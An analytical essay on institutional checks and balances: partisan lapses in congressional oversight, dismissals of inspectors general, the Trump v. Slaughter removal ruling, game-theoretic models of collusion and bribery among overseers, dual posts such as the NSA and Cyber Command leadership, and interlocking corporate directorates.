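One reply is that this describes a breakdown in the separation of powers, not its normal operation. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) distinguishes members who protect Congress's powers whoever is president from "situational constitutionalists", who defend those powers only when the other party holds the White House. On this view, parties do check each other, but the Madisonian check is separate, and Congress has let it lapse. The distinction is sound, but if the lapse recurs whenever one party controls everything, a designer should plan for it.

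A better objection is that Congress has sometimes resisted a president whose own party controlled it. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for power to appoint up to six extra Supreme Court justices. Democrats held about three-quarters of the Senate, yet it voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it. Levinson and Pildes can answer that the Democrats were then really two parties, southern conservatives and New Dealers, and that their argument is strongest when parties are cohesive. The political scientist David Mayhew, in *Divided We Govern* (1991), found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress held about as many high-publicity investigations of the executive under one-party control as under divided control. Kriner and Schwartz, using a longer series of hearings that ran to 2006, found more investigations, and more intensive ones, under divided control. So Congress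 can check a president under one-party control, but party seems to have a large effect on how hard members push, and that effect has probably grown since the parties became more uniform.

The argument also applies outside presidential systems. According to an abstract on the Election Law Blog, the constitutional lawyer Stephen Gardbaum argues that party and electoral systems can combine powers that a constitution separates, and separate powers that it combines. A British prime minister with a large majority faces little resistance from Parliament, although Parliament can remove the government. In a coalition, each partner has its own voters to please and can bring the government down.

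Some proposals to fix this try to change the members' loyalties, and others work with them. The congressional scholars Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein called for more members committed to Congress as an institution, according to a column quoted on the law blog Balkinization (2006). Like Hurwicz's reliance on trustworthy "intervenors", this depends on finding the right people. The other approach accepts party loyalty and gives powers to the opposition. Germany's constitution lets a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, its parliament, force a committee of inquiry, so an investigation doesn't need the consent of the parties under investigation.

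### Who can dismiss the checker

If Congress will not check the president, agencies and officials within the executive branch could. The law professor Neal Katyal proposed this in *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), after the attacks of September 2001, when Congress had passed open-ended laws or none. He wanted agencies with overlapping jobs, so that the State and Defense Departments would have to convince each other, and he pointed to the rivalry between the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He also wanted career officials to have enough job protection to object safely. His model was the Foreign Service, where any employee can send a dissenting cable to the top of the State Department. He wrote that people who do so often win promotion, which gives employees a motive to object.

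Katyal's sharpest example was the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the president and also settles legal disputes between agencies. He thought the two jobs were incompatible because nobody wants an adviser who has ruled against him. By his account, the office approved the president's plans for military commissions and denied that courts could hear Guantánamo detainees' cases, and the Supreme Court rejected both positions. Katyal was not a neutral judge of the office, since he had been lead counsel against the government in the commissions case. But he noted that Republican presidents had appointed seven of the nine justices, so party is an unlikely explanation for the defeats. He proposed moving the disputes to a separate Director of Adjudication, whom the president could overrule.

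The weakness of the plan is that the president appoints the leaders of each part and can usually dismiss them. Events since 2025 have tested the legal limits on dismissal. Inspectors general audit programmes and investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, and report to both the agency's head and Congress. A president may dismiss one, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason specific to that person. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to buildings, devices and networks, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. In a statement quoted by Government Executive (2025), the White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

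Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that the president had almost undoubtedly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could lawfully dismiss them again after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The case was still open in July 2026, with both sides preparing to ask for judgment. This kind of notice rule protects a checker only if Congress uses the notice period to object. Republicans held both houses. Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, joined his Democratic counterpart in asking the president for an explanation, but nobody got their job back.

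Michael Missal, one of the eight, also pointed to the dismissal of Paul Martin, the watchdog for the US foreign aid agency. According to the Daily Record's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026), Missal said it came hours after Martin's office published a report on the risk of waste from dismantling aid programmes. The timing doesn't prove the motive, but other inspectors general could easily conclude that Martin was fired because of the report, whether or not he was.

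The effect on oversight is harder to measure. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that the inspectors general of Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than their 2020–2024 average. The president had dismissed 11 of the 13 people who led those offices. Staffing had also fallen by 19%, and the three offices with the deepest staff cuts had the steepest falls in investigative reports, between 54% and 59%. This suggests that lost staff explain much of the decline, and the 43-day government shutdown in the same half-year may also have contributed. Report counts also cannot show whether the remaining reports have become gentler, as fear of dismissal would make them.

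Official figures look better, with 1,999 reports and $65.6 billion in potential savings in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from CIGIE, the council of inspectors general. But that year began before the dismissals, and audits take months, so some of the work predates them. Empty posts may matter as much as dismissals. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, counted 28 vacancies among 72 inspector general posts in April 2026, 22 of which had lasted more than a year. An acting inspector general who wants the permanent job depends on the president for the nomination.

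Some officials had stronger protection from dismissal than the inspectors general. Since 1914 the law had let presidents dismiss the FTC's five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a rule known as removal for cause. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

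The majority treated dismissal as a tool of accountability, because voters can hold the president responsible for officers who use his power only if he can remove them. The opinion quotes Hamilton's warning that dividing the executive among several people tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The British banking commission made the same complaint about decisions by committee. The opinion adds that officials who are free of the president are often more subservient to Congress, so protecting them from dismissal may change whom they depend on without making them independent. Madison argued in 1789 that the president should be able to remove executive officers. His rule that each department should have little say over the others applied between branches, not between a president and his subordinates.

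The three dissenters answered that independent agencies date back to 1887, when Congress created the railroad regulator that Olney wrote about, and that the majority had left many cases unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several, including those of administrative judges and the civil servants on whom Katyal's plan depends. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the Fed's distinct history. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes that ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

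The agencies keep their powers but lose their independence. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026), which is hostile to the decision, credits Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion with the clearest account of this, although he voted with the majority. Congress gave the agencies broad powers with little guidance, and a president can now direct their use. To take the powers back, Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto. The rivalry between the Antitrust Division and the FTC, which Katyal used as an example of useful rivalry, has also changed, since one person can now dismiss the leaders of both.

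Congress could still slow an agency down by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. Many commissions reserve seats for both parties, so a supermajority rule would use party rivalry as a check by requiring someone from the minority party to agree. These rules prevent an agency from abusing its power, but they cannot make it act. A president who can dismiss the minority members can also leave their seats empty, which stops the commission from acting at all and may suit a president who wants less enforcement.

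### Opposed interests and joint agreement

Even when nobody can dismiss anybody, two parts will resist each other only if a gain for one is a loss for the other. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, built a model in which this opposition limits abuse, provided both bodies must agree before anything happens. The simple numbers below, which are not from the paper, show how this works.

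Suppose a treasury holds 100 each year and a single ruler can divert some of it to himself. Money next year is worth 80% as much to him as money now. If he takes everything, he gets 100 and loses the next election. If he takes r every year and voters keep re-electing him, the payments are worth r + 0.8r + 0.64r + ... = 5r to him. He restrains himself only if 5r is at least 100, so voters have to tolerate the loss of 20 a year. If they set a stricter limit, he does better by taking everything and losing office.

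Adding a second officeholder makes the abuse worse if each can draw on the treasury without asking the other. If one takes r, the other can take the remaining 100 − r, so each holds back only if 5r is at least 100 − r. Each must therefore get about 16.7, and voters lose about 33 a year instead of 20. This is a *common-pool problem*, in which each officeholder ignores the cost of his withdrawals to everyone else.

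The remedy is to have one body set the total that officeholders may take and the other divide it, with nothing paid out unless both agree. The body that sets the total knows that the other will keep the money for itself, so it gains nothing from a larger total and may as well please the voters with a small one.

| Who controls the treasury | Taken from voters each year |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 20 |
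| Two, each drawing separately | about 33 |
| Two, one setting the total and the other dividing it | close to 0 |
| The same two, with a private agreement to share | 20 |

The last row shows how much the outcome depends on the conflict of interest. Two bodies that privately agree to split the proceeds behave like one ruler, and sharing a party can take the place of an explicit agreement. An earlier version of the paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), says that parliamentary systems need carefully designed rules for appointing governments, to prevent collusion. On these numbers, voters lose less when the two bodies collude than when each takes what it can without coordinating. Shleifer and Vishny (1993) found something similar for bribery, where several officials who each set their own price extract more than is good even for them as a group. An institution that creates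 a second part should therefore be warier of giving it a separate budget to spend than of giving it a veto.

The model leaves out outsiders who have money. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) adds them. In its model, a poor majority elects a president who cares about his own group and about money for himself, and a rich minority can sometimes organise and bribe him. Without checks, the president takes what he wants and passes the rest to the poor. He already has the split he prefers, so the rich would have to pay him more than they could save. With checks, he gets nothing for himself, so a modest bribe becomes very attractive.

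With the same round numbers, checks can leave voters worse off. Without checks, the president keeps 20 of the 100 and the poor receive 80. With checks, the poor receive 100 unless the rich organise, which happens with probability q. If the rich do organise, a president who cares mostly about money sells the whole programme and the poor receive nothing. The poor then average 100(1 − q), so checks help them only if q is below 20%. A president who cares more about his own group sells only part of the programme, so the poor lose less.

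Acemoglu and his colleagues used this to explain why voters approved constitutions that strengthened the president in Venezuela in 1999 (72% in favour), Ecuador in 2008 (64%) and Bolivia in 2009 (61%). Supporters did complain that a wealthy oligarchy controlled the legislature. But Acemoglu and his colleagues concede that the presidents never made the point about bribes in their speeches, and that all three were popular and would probably have won their votes for other reasons too. The mechanism is more useful as a warning to designers that checkers with little to lose are cheap to bribe. A good salary that they forfeit if caught raises the price without letting them steal.

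### Making a deal hard to strike

Designers can also make bribes harder to arrange. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting tasks and information among several regulators can guard against capture even when none of them is inherently honest. A regulator who takes bribes needs to know what his silence is worth to the firm. Suppose keeping a secret is worth either 40 or 100 to it. A regulator who sees everything can ask for nearly 100 when that is the value. One who sees only part of the information can't tell which value applies, so he must ask for 40 to be sure the firm will accept. To outbid the firm, the state then has to offer him only 40 for reporting. The result depends on regulators making safe offers like this, and one who gambles on a high price might behave differently.

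Dividing information among inspectors also makes it riskier for any one of them to stay silent. Suppose a chemical firm is hiding a leak that would bring a fine of 100, and that either its laboratory samples or its waste-shipping records could reveal it. If one inspector sees both and the firm pays him 40 to conceal the evidence, he and the firm both gain, and nobody else has the evidence.

Now suppose one inspector gets the samples, another gets the shipping records, and they are forbidden to compare notes. Each inspector values the post at 120 and loses it if caught hiding the leak. Neither the firm nor the first inspector knows whether the second has noticed the leak, but say there is a 50% chance that she has and will report it. The firm offers the first inspector a bribe b, payable only if the leak stays hidden. His expected gain is 0.5b − 0.5 × 120, so he needs a bribe of more than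 120. Hiding the leak is worth only 100 to the firm, so no bribe suits them both. The firm could try to bribe the second inspector too, but if she has noticed nothing, the offer would give her a reason to look.

The protection disappears if the second inspector is lax. If she reports with probability p, a deal is possible whenever 100(1 − p) exceeds 120p, or when p is below about 45%. At 20%, the first inspector will accept any offer above 30. Gujarat's rechecks covered only 20% of readings, but if they were chosen at random, an auditor who falsified five readings would have about a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked.

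*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) applies similar reasoning to inspections before an accident and investigations after one. It assumes that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. If the cost of hiding a bribe rises with the square of its size, two bribes of 5 cost half as much to hide as one of 10. An agency that does both jobs can collude cheaply by spreading its bribes over more occasions. When the agencies are separate, the inspector can safely take a bribe on fewer occasions, because a later investigator may uncover both the firm's neglect and the bribe. Separation therefore makes capture cheaper to prevent, and in the model it also makes investigations after accidents more frequent. Some earlier models got their result by adding an overseer who could not be bribed, but in this one both agencies can be.

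Hiriart and her colleagues offer only examples as evidence. Canada's Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, and investigated crashes. Concern about the department's independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy instead merged the office that wrote its safety policy with the one that conducted safety oversight. The researchers doubted that this was wise, and in 2014 the department separated the two jobs again. Neither reorganisation tests the model, because nobody measured bribery or accidents under both arrangements with other things equal.

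Keeping overseers apart has a drawback that these models mostly leave out. Some leaks can be found only by comparing the samples with the shipping records, so two inspectors who aren't allowed to talk to each other would both miss them. An official who served in both offices could make the comparison, but would also know what each office had found and could take a bribe from the firm to keep both quiet.

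## When one person holds posts in two parts at once

An official who worked in both inspection offices at the same time would hold a *dual post*. She could combine the two offices' knowledge, and she could settle a quarrel between them in an afternoon because she would have authority in both.

The first problem is divided loyalty. In 2008 Stephen Friedman chaired the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York while serving as a director of Goldman Sachs. That September Goldman became a bank holding company supervised by the Federal Reserve, and Fed policy then barred Friedman from owning Goldman shares. The New York Fed requested a waiver for him, and he bought more shares while the request was pending. He resigned in May 2009. Reserve Bank directors do not supervise banks, and nobody showed that Goldman gained anything, but outsiders could not tell which institution he was serving.

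A second problem is *self-review*, in which a person judges a decision that he or she helped make. In 1801 President John Adams appointed his secretary of state, John Marshall, as chief justice and asked him to stay on as secretary of state for a while. In the last weeks of Adams's term, Marshall sealed the commissions of several new justices of the peace but failed to get them all delivered. William Marbury sued for his, and in 1803 Marshall wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Marbury v. Madison*, a case that arose from his own oversight. He held that Marbury had a right to the commission but that the Court could not order its delivery.

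A dual post can also let one part steer another, because whoever gives out the second job gains power over the person who wants to keep it. An *incompatibility rule*, which bars one person from holding two given posts at once, can remove that power. The best-known example, in the US Constitution, began as a rule against bribery.

### The ban on members of Congress holding federal office

The Incompatibility Clause bars anyone who holds "any Office under the United States" from being a member of either house of Congress at the same time. *One Person, One Office* (Calabresi and Larsen, 1994) traced the clause to eighteenth-century Britain. The revolution of 1688 had moved power from the Crown to Parliament, but kings could still give members of Parliament paid offices, pensions and titles, and many members voted as the king wanted. In 1701 Parliament passed a law to exclude all such officeholders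 from the House of Commons, but the ban never took effect. A compromise four years later let a member become a minister if he gave up his seat and won it back in a new election, and this requirement lasted into the twentieth century.

Royal governors in America bought support in the same way, so most of the newly independent states banned the practice. The Articles of Confederation, the first national constitution, also stopped delegates to Congress from holding paid federal offices. This rule was meant to stop delegates from giving themselves well-paid jobs. The Heritage Foundation's *The Incompatibility Clause* points out that it cannot have been meant to keep branches apart, because the national government then had only one permanent branch.

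At the Philadelphia Convention in 1787, the delegates disagreed mainly about how far to restrict members of Congress from taking other offices. An incompatibility rule lets a member resign and take the office, while an ineligibility rule makes the member wait until a set period has passed, even after resigning. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina thought that broad ineligibility would keep talented men out of Congress, while Roger Sherman of Connecticut feared that without it the president would gain too much influence. The vote on a broad version tied at five states to five. The compromise let members resign to take most offices, but if Congress had created a civil office or raised its pay during a member's elected term, that member could not take it until the term ran out. Calabresi and Larsen found only one speaker, Elbridge Gerry, who connected the incompatibility rule with the separation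 of powers, and for him it was a secondary concern. But according to Georgetown Law's annotated list of scholarship on the clause, law professor Harold Bruff argued in 2007 that the incompatibility rule was meant to prevent corruption by ensuring that different people write the laws and carry them out.

The clause covers only members of Congress. The text does not stop one person from serving as both judge and executive officer, sitting in both houses, or holding federal and state office together. So Calabresi and Larsen concluded that the original design separated institutions more than people. Chief Justice Oliver Ellsworth went to France as an envoy in 1799 without leaving the Court, and Charles Carroll sat in both the US Senate and the Maryland Senate until Maryland banned the combination. Custom and state law later ruled out most of these combinations. By 1994, 47 states barred at least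 some combinations of state and federal office, and 28 forbade judges to practise law.

The clause has only partly worked as a rule against bribery. It made selling a vote for a job less attractive, because the member must give up a seat and its seniority. Few members could expect a job anyway. Of 357 representatives who left the House between 1966 and 1974, four went to federal executive posts and three became federal judges. But the clause does not cover members' families and staff. Calabresi and Larsen listed more than 20 relatives of members who had held federal posts under the three most recent presidents, including a senator's wife who was deputy head of the aviation regulator. Her husband had cast a key vote for the president's budget. They did not suggest that she was unqualified, and they admitted that nobody can measure how often such appointments buy votes, since neither side has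 reason to disclose the bargain.

Calabresi and Larsen thought the clause, which was designed to protect Congress from the president, had mainly made the president more independent of Congress, an effect its drafters had not foreseen. The Constitution gives the president few powers of his own, and much of his strength comes from choosing and dismissing the people who run the departments. Without the clause, a president who needed votes in Congress would have had to give the best posts to its powerful members, and could hardly have dismissed them afterwards. The chairman of a congressional committee on the armed forces might have become secretary of defense as well. Calabresi and Larsen called congressional committees the "stunted growths of parliamentary ministries", and believed the clause had "almost single handedly" stopped them from growing into a parliamentary government.

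The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. A president without the clause would surely have come under pressure to appoint committee chairmen. But in a parliamentary system the legislature can remove the government by withdrawing its support, and Congress cannot remove a president that way, whoever sits in the Cabinet. Calabresi and Larsen themselves note that Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands and Luxembourg bar ministers from sitting in parliament, yet political scientists class all four as parliamentary. They compare an America without the clause to France, where a president can lose control of domestic policy to a prime minister from the opposing party, but France also makes ministers give up their seats. The president's separate election and fixed term probably did more to prevent parliamentary government than the clause did.

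### The case for putting ministers in the legislature

Lloyd Cutler, who was White House counsel to Presidents Carter and Clinton, wanted the ban repealed. He belonged to the Committee on the Constitutional System, a reform group that blamed the separation of president and Congress for deadlock, chronic deficits and conflicting diplomacy. The argument was that voters choose a president for his programme, but Congress can reject it or amend it beyond recognition, and neither is then accountable for the result. Cutler thought that members who sat in the Cabinet would "increase the intimacy" between the two branches and give them a sense of shared responsibility. Another reformer, Donald Robinson, added that the ban no longer protected much, because presidents could already give jobs to members' friends. Under one of the group's drafts, Congress would have opened 25 to 50 executive offices to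 sitting members, and the president would have had to appoint members to at least four of them.

Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice in the early nineteenth century, had already complained that the clause made presidents send their bills through members who did not know or care much about them, so nobody defended the government's measures in public. He also thought it encouraged secret deals.

Calabresi and Larsen answered that a member in the Cabinet would remain an independent politician with a district to please, and would keep fighting the president from inside his administration. They argued that districts whose representatives ran a department would get more than their share of federal money. They also doubted that deadlock had the cause Cutler described. David Mayhew counted 267 major laws passed between 1947 and 1990 and found that they passed about as often under divided party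 control as under one-party control. That finding is about which party holds which branch, so it bears only indirectly on whether members should run departments.

Britain shows what Cutler hoped for and why it would be hard to copy. Ministers sit in Parliament, where they defend their own bills and answer questions about their departments. But a prime minister also gets her way because she can usually call an election and her party controls who may stand as its candidate. Cutler's proposal would not have provided either of these.

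The overlap also gives the government a powerful means of controlling the House of Commons, much as the drafters of the American clause feared. Ministers must vote with the government or resign. A 1975 law allows at most 95 ministers to sit and vote in the Commons, so if a government held a bare majority of 326 of the 650 seats, about 29% of its MPs could be ministers. Ministers' unpaid aides are also expected to vote with the government, which raises the share of its MPs under this pressure. To compensate, the Commons partly separates the two by a convention that ministers stay off the select committees that examine their departments.

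Calabresi and Larsen concluded from these disputes that an incompatibility rule always helps the weaker of the two institutions it separates. It protects judges from an executive that could offer them better jobs, and states from a federal government that could offer the same to their officials. This is a useful first guess for a designer, but "always" is too strong, because a new and weak body may gain more from sharing a leader with an established one than it loses in independence.

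### One commander for two cyber agencies

US Cyber Command, the military command that attacks and defends computer networks, was such a body. When it began work in 2010, it shared a site with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and used the agency's staff, equipment and expertise. One officer led both. According to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*, the government meant the arrangement to be temporary, but it is still in place.

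The case for having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command rests on their different uses for access to an adversary's network. The NSA wants to stay hidden and listen, while Cyber Command may want to shut the network down, which usually reveals the intrusion and ends the listening. Under separate leaders, each of these disputes could go up to the secretary of defense or the White House. A single leader knows what both sides would lose and can decide at once. Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, then President Trump's nominee for the two posts, told senators in January 2026 that the structure was "a very effective construct" because it gives unity of command and helps combine cyber operations with conventional ones.

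The same example shows the weakness. Suppose access to a network yields intelligence worth 10 a month for another six months, and an attack today would be worth 40 but would end the access. Someone who values both missions equally keeps listening, because 60 is more than 40. A general who has spent his career supporting combat, and who counts military gains double, values the attack at 80 and goes ahead. A separate head of the NSA would have objected, and the dispute would have left a record that others could examine. When one person holds both posts, the decision may look like ordinary coordination, and outsiders may never learn of the conflict.

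Critics also say that two organisations of this size are too much for one person to run, and that the NSA serves diplomats and the president as well as military commanders. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended separate leaders, but he kept the dual post. A 2022 review led by Joseph Dunford, a retired general, also favoured keeping it. Congress has forbidden a split until Cyber Command has its own command systems and the tools to work independently. That protects current operations, but it may also delay Cyber Command's independence, because the command has less reason to build its own tools while it can borrow the NSA's.

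Dismissing someone who holds two posts also leaves both vacant. In April 2025 Trump removed General Timothy Haugh, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command. ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd Confirmed as USCYBERCOM, NSA Leader* reports that another officer then ran both as acting head until March 2026, when the Senate confirmed Rudd 71 to 29.

Rudd began a rapid reorganisation of the NSA in September 2026, replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", one of them for combat support. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that a main aim is to get intelligence to battlefields faster, and that it is unclear how the change will affect the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command. Critics of the dual post would expect the military mission to set the intelligence agency's priorities in this way. But the United States had been at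 war with Iran that year, and a separate NSA director might well have done the same.

### Several jobs in one administration

In 1994 Calabresi and Larsen wrote that the federal government kept "quite strictly" to one person, one office. They warned that, apart from the ban on members of Congress holding other federal offices, this was a custom that no court would enforce. Since 2025 the Trump administration has repeatedly departed from this custom. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets a president temporarily fill many vacant posts with officials the Senate has confirmed for other jobs. The usual limit is 210 days, or 300 for posts that are empty when a new president takes office, and a pending nomination extends it.

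In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio also became acting national security adviser, the first person to hold both posts since Henry Kissinger in the 1970s. The adviser's job includes making sure that the president hears the views of every department, so Rubio had to referee disputes involving his own. But the president may prefer a single adviser who can both settle policy and carry it out, and he can still consult anyone he likes. Neither job exists to oversee the other, so the main loss is in the quality of advice.

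Holding two posts is more serious when one of them is in a watchdog office. The Office of Special Counsel investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers and enforces limits on officials' political activity. The Office of Government Ethics reviews senior officials' finances for conflicts of interest. Early in 2025 Trump dismissed the heads of both and made Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, acting head of each, followed by Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Each man then ran both the office that checked his own financial disclosures and the office that could investigate complaints against his own agency. Recusal, in which an official steps aside from a particular case, would deal with the disclosures but not with a Cabinet member's interest in how these offices treat the rest of the Cabinet.

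In April 2025 the Office of Special Counsel dropped its challenge to the mass dismissal of probationary workers, which its previous head had pursued. The dual post may not have caused the change. A full-time head who owed the job to the president might have done the same, and the president could have dismissed one who refused. But the dual post removed the chance that someone with no other duties would grow attached to the office and defend it, which is the motive Madison relied on.

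Russell Vought's two jobs show how one part can steer another through a shared person. Congress had the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on yearly budgets. In February 2025 Vought, the White House budget director, also became the bureau's acting head. He told its staff to stop most of their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next quarter's funding. The budget office had no power to do this, but Vought could do it as the bureau's acting head.

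Stephen Miran's case suggests that a leave of absence may not be enough to separate two posts. In September 2025 the Senate voted 48 to 47 to confirm Miran, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, as a governor of the Federal Reserve. He took unpaid leave from the council instead of resigning. At his first meeting he was the only member to vote for an interest rate cut of half a percentage point, twice the size his colleagues chose. He had argued for lower rates before, so the vote may have been sincere. But a governor who expects to return to the White House still has a reason to please the president while on leave.

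### Overlap as a means of control

Chinese state firms overlap posts by design, whereas in these American cases the overlap is an exception that officials defend as temporary or convenient. The Communist Party calls its policy "two-way entry and cross-appointment". Members of a firm's Party committee join its board of directors and its management, and directors and managers who belong to the Party join the committee. Under Party regulations in force since December 2019, the same person should generally be both Party secretary and chairman of the board. A general manager who is a Party member usually serves as deputy secretary. In firms that the central government controls, a second, full-time deputy secretary normally sits on the board but holds no management job.

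Major business decisions go first to the Party committee, then to the board or the managers. Suppose a board has nine members, four of whom also sit on the committee. Party discipline requires those four to support the committee's decision, so it needs only one more vote to pass. The chairman, who has already led the committee's discussion as Party secretary, runs the board meeting. The board can still legally refuse, but its most influential members would be reviewing their own decision.

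The policy does address a real problem, since a state firm has no private owner watching the money and its managers may run it for their own benefit. A committee that reports to a higher authority can restrain them. Government policy also calls for outside directors to hold a majority on many of these boards, though the state usually chooses those directors too. In a study of listed state firms, Ma Lianfu and colleagues (2013) found that firms whose committee and board shared more members had more surplus workers but less excess pay for executives. This fits the idea that overlap transmits the Party's priorities, which include keeping people in work. But the Party may instead have placed more of its people in firms where jobs were already a sensitive subject, and the study could not fully separate the two explanations.

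So sharing people can be a very effective way to give one part control of another. That works if the Party committee is meant to direct the board, but it defeats the purpose if the board is meant to check the committee.

### Rules that limit shared directors

Company law in several countries limits overlap between boards. The limits differ because the harm they guard against differs.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law of 1914, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. A person who knows both firms' prices and plans can help them avoid competing, even without an explicit deal, and the government need not prove that this happened. The ban applies when each firm has more than about $50 million in capital, but it exempts firms whose competing sales are small, such as less than 2% of one firm's total sales or less than 4% of each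 firm's total. The usual remedy is that the director leaves one of the boards. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies moved into each other's markets and the Federal Trade Commission was looking into their shared directors. The rule is easy to enforce because officials need only compare lists of names and sales figures, but it doesn't cover friends who sit on different boards.

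A German public company has a management board that runs it and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss the managers. The law bars anyone from sitting on both, so that nobody reviews their own work. If a manager falls ill, a supervisory board member may stand in for up to a year but may not act as a supervisor during that time. The law also bars some indirect overlaps. If a manager of company A supervises company B, a manager of B may not supervise A, since each would be judging someone who could retaliate.

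Because of this separation, supervisors depend on the managers for much of what they know. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist. Its supervisory board had not uncovered the fraud. Parliament responded in 2021 by requiring listed companies to have an audit committee and by letting the committee's members get information, through their chair, directly from the heads of departments such as internal audit. This gives supervisors direct access to information, one of the main benefits of a dual post, without anyone holding two jobs.

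The British rules for ring-fenced banks allow some overlap but cap it. After the 2008 crisis, Britain made its largest banks put ordinary deposits into a separate company, so that losses in investment banking would not endanger them. The two companies still have the same owner, and a board full of the owner's executives could undo the separation by approving whatever the group wanted. Under the rules that took effect in 2019, at least half of the ring-fenced bank's board must be independent, as must the chair, and no more than a third may be current employees or directors of other parts of the group. A board of 12 can therefore include four people from the group, who can explain its plans but need three more votes for a majority. A cap suits parts that must cooperate every day, but it is a weaker safeguard than a ban, because the group's directors usually know more than the independent ones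 and can persuade them.

### What studies of shared directors have measured

Most of the measurable evidence on dual posts comes from company boards, because companies publish their directors' names. It covers directors shared by separate companies, not people who serve in both an overseer and the body it oversees, so it is more useful for studying how shared people carry information than how they review their own work.

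The best-designed study uses a 2011 Italian law that banned people from holding posts in competing banks. *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* (Barone, Schivardi and Sette, 2025) uses Italy's register of loans to compare what different banks charged the same borrower before and after the ban. Banks that had shared directors cut their rates by about 14 basis points (0.14 percentage points) relative to other banks, or €1,400 a year on a loan of €1 million. A change in a firm's riskiness cannot easily explain the result, because the study compares loans to the same firm. The study does not show whether the shared directors passed on prices or simply made their banks less eager to compete.

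Using American data, Gopalan, Li and Žaldokas found in *Do Board Connections between Product Market Peers Impede Competition?* that a firm's gross margin rose by 0.8 percentage points after it began sharing a director with a competitor. This agrees with the Italian result, but it is weaker evidence because firms choose their directors. A company that expects its market to become more profitable may more easily attract an experienced director who already knows the industry.

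Shared directors may also spread bad practices. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many American companies secretly backdated their executives' stock options to days when the share price was low, which made the options more valuable. Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, estimated that a firm was about a third more likely to start backdating if it shared a director with a firm that already did. That would raise a 6% chance to 8%. A director may have brought the idea from one firm to the other, or firms with lax standards may have preferred the same kind of director.

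The information can be valuable to shareholders too. Larcker, So and Wang (2013), in *Boardroom Centrality and Firm Performance*, ranked American companies by how well their directors connected them to other boards. Buying shares in the best-connected companies and betting against the least connected would have earned an average of 4.68% a year. The researchers thought investors had been slow to recognise the connections' value. But good directors get many invitations and can choose the firms with the best prospects. Some of the profit may also have come from weaker competition of the kind the Italian study found.

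Every extra post also takes time. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, found that companies were less profitable when most of their outside directors sat on three or more boards, and that such boards were less likely to replace a chief executive after poor results. The link with profits may arise only because struggling companies have trouble recruiting directors with time to spare. Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, avoided this problem by studying directors who lost a seat only because a merger had abolished the board. The other companies they served then became more profitable, and the directors were more likely to join committees there, which do much of a board's detailed checking.

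## When people move, or are lent, between the overseer and the overseen

A shared director has power on each board, but overseers also share people with the bodies they oversee in looser ways. A regulator can let a company's own engineers sign approvals on its behalf or station its inspectors in the company's building, and its staff can leave for jobs in the industry. All of these bring the regulator knowledge it would otherwise lack, but also give the people involved some reason to care what the company thinks of them.

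### Boeing engineers who sign for the regulator

Airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every calculation, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees make many of these findings. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

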